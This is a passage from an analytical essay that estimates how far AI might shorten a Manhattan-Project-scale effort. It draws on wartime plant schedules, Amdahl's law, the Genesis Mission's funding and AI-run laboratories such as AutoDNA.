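The wartime record supports their caution. S-50 took nine months to get all its racks running, and K-27 took nearly nine to build. Both were copies, and the Army was in a hurry for at least part of that time. Industry could not double every six months unless most new factories went up faster than that.

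### The project as a budget

Berg and Ho define an "AI Manhattan Project" as one in which the government starts the project, pools private companies' AI chips and spends a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program at its peak. Matching the Manhattan Project's share would take $122 billion a year, and matching Apollo's would take $244 billion. They calculate that with the Apollo figure for three years, the project could train a model by the end of 2027 with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, roughly two years ahead of the trend.

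The share of GDP is a poor guide to speed, however. Berg and Ho found that American buyers of AI hardware were already on course to spend about $230 billion a year, so private companies could match Apollo's share of GDP without a national project. A government would mainly add consolidation, which they think would by itself bring the largest training runs forward by about a year. They also warn that some work must happen in sequence. Before a very large training run, developers carry out smaller experiments and "derisking runs", the industry's equivalent of pilot plants, and more money shortens these only so far.

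Their post was partly a response to a proposal sent to Congress. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) includes a letter to congressional leaders dated November 19, 2024. The commission's top recommendation that year was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or beat people at every intellectual task. It also wanted the defense secretary to give items in the AI industry a DX rating, the highest in today's priority system. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter critical of the idea, says in *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* that the passage reads like an insertion, because AGI and the Manhattan Project seem to appear nowhere else in the 800-page report.

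Groves would have recognized the proposal's DX rating, but he used his own top rating, AAA, for only about 3.5 percent of his spending. When one transformer factory held more than 100 AAA orders, it could no longer use the rating to decide which to fill first. A DX rating for the whole AI industry would put AI companies ahead of other customers but would not determine which AI company's order came first.

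In *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an Army general and a scholar at CSIS, a Washington think tank, suggest calling up engineers from the Reserve and the National Guard for short surges of data center construction. They concede that today's race differs greatly from 1942 because it uses known mathematics and model designs, and so needs a wide network of firms more than secluded scientists. Most AI data centers are therefore copies of existing designs.

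### The Genesis Mission after a year

Trump's *Executive Order 14363*, signed on November 24, 2025, launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directed the Department of Energy to build a platform of supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI agents that would test hypotheses and automate research. It also gave the department 240 days to review which federal laboratories and production facilities could do AI-directed experiments and manufacturing. This is the part closest to a plant that AI would run, but it required only a review. The order created no new power to claim materials or workers, and much of the rest depended on funding from Congress.

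The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the Genesis Mission's first year. By the end of that year, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to AI models and other help. But Congress had not passed a budget for 2027, and both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft offered about $468 million for work related to Genesis. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that it was "limited by funding".

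By Berg and Ho's measure, the Senate's figure is about 1/260 of a Manhattan Project. The agencies' and companies' commitments together come to about 6 percent of one peak year, and they may cover several years. Some of the money may also be coming from other research. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil disputes reports that his office has diverted research funds to Genesis. Earlier in 2026, while Congress was debating the $1.2 billion request, IFP, a think tank that broadly supports the effort, noted in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that most of the money for the early awards came from the department's regular budget.

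IFP's main complaint is that the Manhattan Project had one goal and Genesis has 26, from fusion energy to water forecasting. Parallel paths protect a project when success on any one is enough. A better water forecast doesn't make up for a late fusion reactor, so Genesis pays for many paths without getting that protection.

Its stated aim is also modest beside Groves's. Genesis is supposed to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

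### Laboratories that AI already runs

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents design and run DNA experiments from one typed request. People only restock chemicals and service the machines. According to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), a secondhand account of a paper in Nature, the system operates more than 20 types of equipment and ran concurrent procedures 3.2 times faster. Its DNA yields matched those of experts but apparently did not exceed them.

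At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system proposes and designs experiments on yeast and interprets the results. The university's own account, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), describes "minimal human intervention". People still handled some of the physical tasks and set the limits of the research, according to *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* from The Brighter Side of News. Generating hypotheses already took far fewer resources than testing them. The system produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids, and the researchers picked five of the amino acids for testing.

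American laboratories are at a similar stage or slightly behind. Robots at one federal laboratory mix chemicals for new catalysts, but scientists choose the settings and do the analysis, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *AI and Robotics Are Speeding Up Discovery*. A researcher there hopes that AI will soon close the loop. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026) explains that such systems are being built because experiments have to keep pace with AI if science is to benefit from its speed. Breakdowns still interrupt the work. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock with students on call for repairs.

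All of these are benches of small instruments. A pilot plant has pumps, welds and cooling water, and most of the trouble at Y-12 came from things like these.

### How much of the schedule was thinking

Suppose a share *s* of the critical path is thinking work, and AI does that work *k* times faster. The project then takes

(1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*

of its former time. Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law. If thinking takes 30 percent of the critical path and AI does it ten times faster, the result is 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73, so a project of 100 weeks takes 73. If the AI were infinitely fast, the project would still take 70 weeks.

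K-25 spent about 13 of its 32 months (41%) on research and design, and B Reactor about 8 of its 26 (31%). But research is partly physical work, such as making and testing barrier samples, and start-up, which took about five months at each plant, is partly thinking, such as working out what went wrong. The table therefore uses three definitions of thinking time, all with AI thinking ten times faster.

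| What counts as thinking | K-25 share | K-25 duration (actual: 32 months) | B Reactor share | B Reactor duration (actual: 26 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of research and design | 0.20 | 26.2 months | 0.15 | 22.4 months |
| All research and design | 0.41 | 20.3 months | 0.31 | 18.8 months |
| Research, design and start-up | 0.56 | 15.8 months | 0.50 | 14.3 months |

The middle row follows the natural reading of the dates and makes K-25 about 1.6 times as fast and B Reactor about 1.4 times as fast. The bottom row overstates the speedup because, at B Reactor, Wheeler and his colleagues identified xenon within days, and most of the remaining delay came from loading uranium and connecting cooling water.

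In the middle row, infinitely fast thinking would shorten K-25 by only another 1.3 months, while halving the wait for components would shorten it by seven months. If AI only doubled the speed of thinking, which is roughly the Genesis goal, K-25 would take 25.5 months and B Reactor 22.

To reach Davidson and Hadshar's factor of 2 to 4, AI would also have to speed up the physical work. If it did this *m* times faster, the duration would be

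(1 − *s*) ÷ *m* + *s* ÷ *k*

Halving the schedules would require physical work to go about 1.3 times as fast at K-25 and 1.5 times as fast at B Reactor. Cutting them to a quarter would require about three times the speed at both. The smaller speedups look attainable if AI can get parts, drawings and workers to the right place in the right order, but a threefold speedup looks doubtful. Portsmouth's builders used 46 percent fewer labor hours per stage than the wartime crews, but their plant still took well over a year longer to build than K-25.

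This comparison is somewhat unfair to Davidson and Hadshar, who start from ordinary factories. Groves had already removed much of the waiting that slows an ordinary project, so AI would have less to remove from his project.

The formula also treats a project as a single, fixed sequence of steps, so it probably overstates the saving at K-25. Construction took up almost none of the critical path there, but only because the pumps and barriers were ready later than the building. If AI had delivered a barrier design a year earlier, construction would have held up the project, because crews did not start pouring concrete until October 1943.

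### What AI might have found sooner

The barrier is where AI could have saved the most time. Research on it held up K-25 until January 1944, and it required making, testing and adjusting many recipes, which is the kind of search robotic laboratories are meant for. If they had shortened K-25's 13 months of research by AutoDNA's factor of 3.2, the research would have taken four months and the whole plant about 23. This is only an illustration, since handling DNA samples is very different from plating nickel. The estimate also covers only inventing the barrier. Someone would still have had to build the production lines and learn to make acceptable pieces on them.

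Xenon is a less convincing example than people might expect, because nobody could calculate from theory how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons. An AI system in 1943 could have listed every known fission by-product and flagged those that might absorb neutrons, as Wheeler nearly did, but somebody still had to measure the absorption. The best place to do that was X-10, where Babcock had decided not to press the operators for finer measurements. An AI supervisor that knew how small B Reactor's reserve was might have insisted on them. X-10 started more than ten months before B, so a good measurement would have left time to load and connect all the spare channels, which could have saved most of the four months lost to xenon.

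The S-50 thermal diffusion plant is the best case for using AI to connect information held by separate groups. Abelson had good results by January 1942, Murphree suggested using thermal diffusion for partial enrichment in 1943, and Y-12 was short of enriched feed from the day it started. Few people knew all three facts because of secrecy and because the Navy ran its own program. An AI system with access to everything might have connected them a year earlier, but this would have saved a few weeks at most.

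Poor planning also accounted for some of the time listed as physical in the table. At Y-12, draftsmen could not keep up with the builders, and parts arrived in the wrong order. Contractors ordered late because they could not predict what they would need. An AI system that updated every drawing and parts list at once should do much better. This is the strongest reason to think the middle row of the table is too pessimistic.

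AI could also make parallel paths cheaper. When Groves split the barrier work in two, Urey objected that both teams needed the same few chemists. Copies of an AI system would remove that conflict, at least for the work chemists don't do by hand. Still, this may do little to change how many paths are worth pursuing. In Nelson's fighter example, where each month was worth $1 million, the best number of prototypes was three at $10 million each. If AI halved that price, the best number would rise only to four.

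The larger problem with letting AI manage many paths is that they might all fail for the same reason. Groves's routes had different inventors, who disagreed loudly. If one AI model designed all of them, one oversight could affect every plant, and three paths that share half their risk can be more likely to all fail than two independent ones. A manager could use different models for different plants, or give one plant to a human team, but this would help only if the models made different mistakes.

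### Pumps, machinists and copies

K-25's last pumps needed eight months of production, however good the drawings were. An AI system might have spotted the shortage of machinists at Allis-Chalmers in the spring instead of the summer, but it could not have done their work.

Component production limits the schedule more as the number of plants grows, because design happens once but every plant needs its own parts. Suppose three plants like K-25 had shared suppliers that could not expand, so that the 14 months for components became 42. Without AI, the last plant would have been ready after 60 months (13 + 42 + 5). With AI doing the research and design ten times faster, it would have been ready after about 48. The time saved falls from 37 percent for one plant to 20 percent for three. The same limit applies to the argument that inexpensive AI designs would let a country build dozens of new plants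 at once, since each plant would need its own transformers.

Suppliers can expand, as Chrysler did when it converted a factory to plate K-25's tanks. Davidson and Hadshar expect existing factories to switch to making robots before anyone has to build many new ones. But the wartime conversions took months, and they worked because the government was willing to let other customers wait.

Some waits don't depend on suppliers, such as the five months DuPont allowed for uranium to sit in a reactor and then lose most of its radioactivity.

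### Robots and simulation

Believers in fast AI-directed industry have two good replies to this. The first is that robots will do the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a humanoid robot could do six times as much as an average worker, because it would work day and night and match the best workers. At that rate, about 22,000 robots could replace the Manhattan Project's peak workforce of nearly 130,000. By their count, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, none of them capable of this, so the robots' lack of skill is a bigger obstacle than their number.

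Robots would have helped B Reactor more than K-25, since construction took 12 of B Reactor's 26 months. If robots had halved construction time and AI had sped up the design, B Reactor would have taken about 13 months. But robots also need factories. Davidson and Hadshar note that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and that doubling it in five months would mean building new factories in weeks instead of the usual year or two. They expect that to be very expensive, if it's possible at all without better technology.

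The other reply, that simulation can replace a lot of testing, is often right when the physics is known. Any competent reactor simulation today includes xenon, so engineers could find B Reactor's fault before pouring concrete. For a process nobody has run, the simulation lacks the measurements it needs. A computer model of Hanford's swelling graphite, for example, would have needed data from a reactor as intense as the ones DuPont was building. IFP makes a similar point about Genesis, that AI will not speed up all fields equally because some lack data or instruments. Gil told FedScoop that staff at the national laboratories are still cleaning up datasets and upgrading instruments.

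Simulation would probably have been most useful at Y-12. The magnets dragged the vacuum tanks through ordinary mechanics, which a decent model would have shown. The dirt in the oil lines would have been harder to catch, because a simulation assumes clean pipes unless someone specifies otherwise.

### First plants and copies

K-27 and Hanford's H Reactor come close to a natural experiment on how much a finished design speeds construction. Their builders started with finished designs, as they would if AI had done all the research instantly. K-27 went up quickly, but H, which General Electric built without wartime priority, took a month longer than B Reactor from approval to first operation. So a finished design saved a lot of time while the factories and crews were still running, but almost none when they had to start again.

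AI might preserve some of that continuity. A system that had directed the first plant could direct the second, even years later, without forgetting anything, whereas DuPont's engineers left Hanford in 1946. Savannah River suggests how much time this could save. Testing between completion and operation took five months for the first reactor there and one month for the last. If the operators had tested the L and K reactors with everything they knew by the end, they would have saved about six months in total. But an AI system's memory would not have kept Hanford's graphite supplier in production.

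The wartime plants are therefore a better guide to building the first plant of its kind than to copying one. K-25 and B Reactor show where the time goes when nobody has run the process before, and how faults that appear only at full scale can cause delays. They suggest that AI could shorten such a project by a quarter to a third by thinking faster, and by more if it also managed the suppliers well. K-27, S-50 and xAI's Colossus, which was built in four months, are better guides to copying a plant, where thinking is a small part of the critical path. AI would help there mainly by supervising construction and handling purchasing.

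Prometheus, a Genesis project on nuclear energy, will test some of this on plants that are in between. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026), the project will use AI to design, license, manufacture, construct and operate reactors, with people checking the work. The award is $60 million over three years, if Congress provides the money, and industry has added more than $200 million. The laboratory aims to make the schedule at least twice as fast.

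Even instant thinking could halve a schedule by itself only if thinking took up at least half of it. If AI made the thinking ten times faster, that share would have to be at least 56 percent. Nuclear power comes closer to these shares than wartime Hanford did, because licensing consists largely of writing and checking documents. The NRC's review of the NuScale design took almost 42 months. Suppose a reactor needs a review that long and then five years of construction, 102 months in all. If AI made the review ten times faster, the project would take about 64 months. Halving the schedule to 51 months would also require finishing construction 13 months sooner.

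Even the assumption that review could be ten times faster is optimistic. If human reviewers had to do a fifth of the work at their present speed, review would shrink from 42 months to about 12 instead of 4, and the builders would have to save another eight months.
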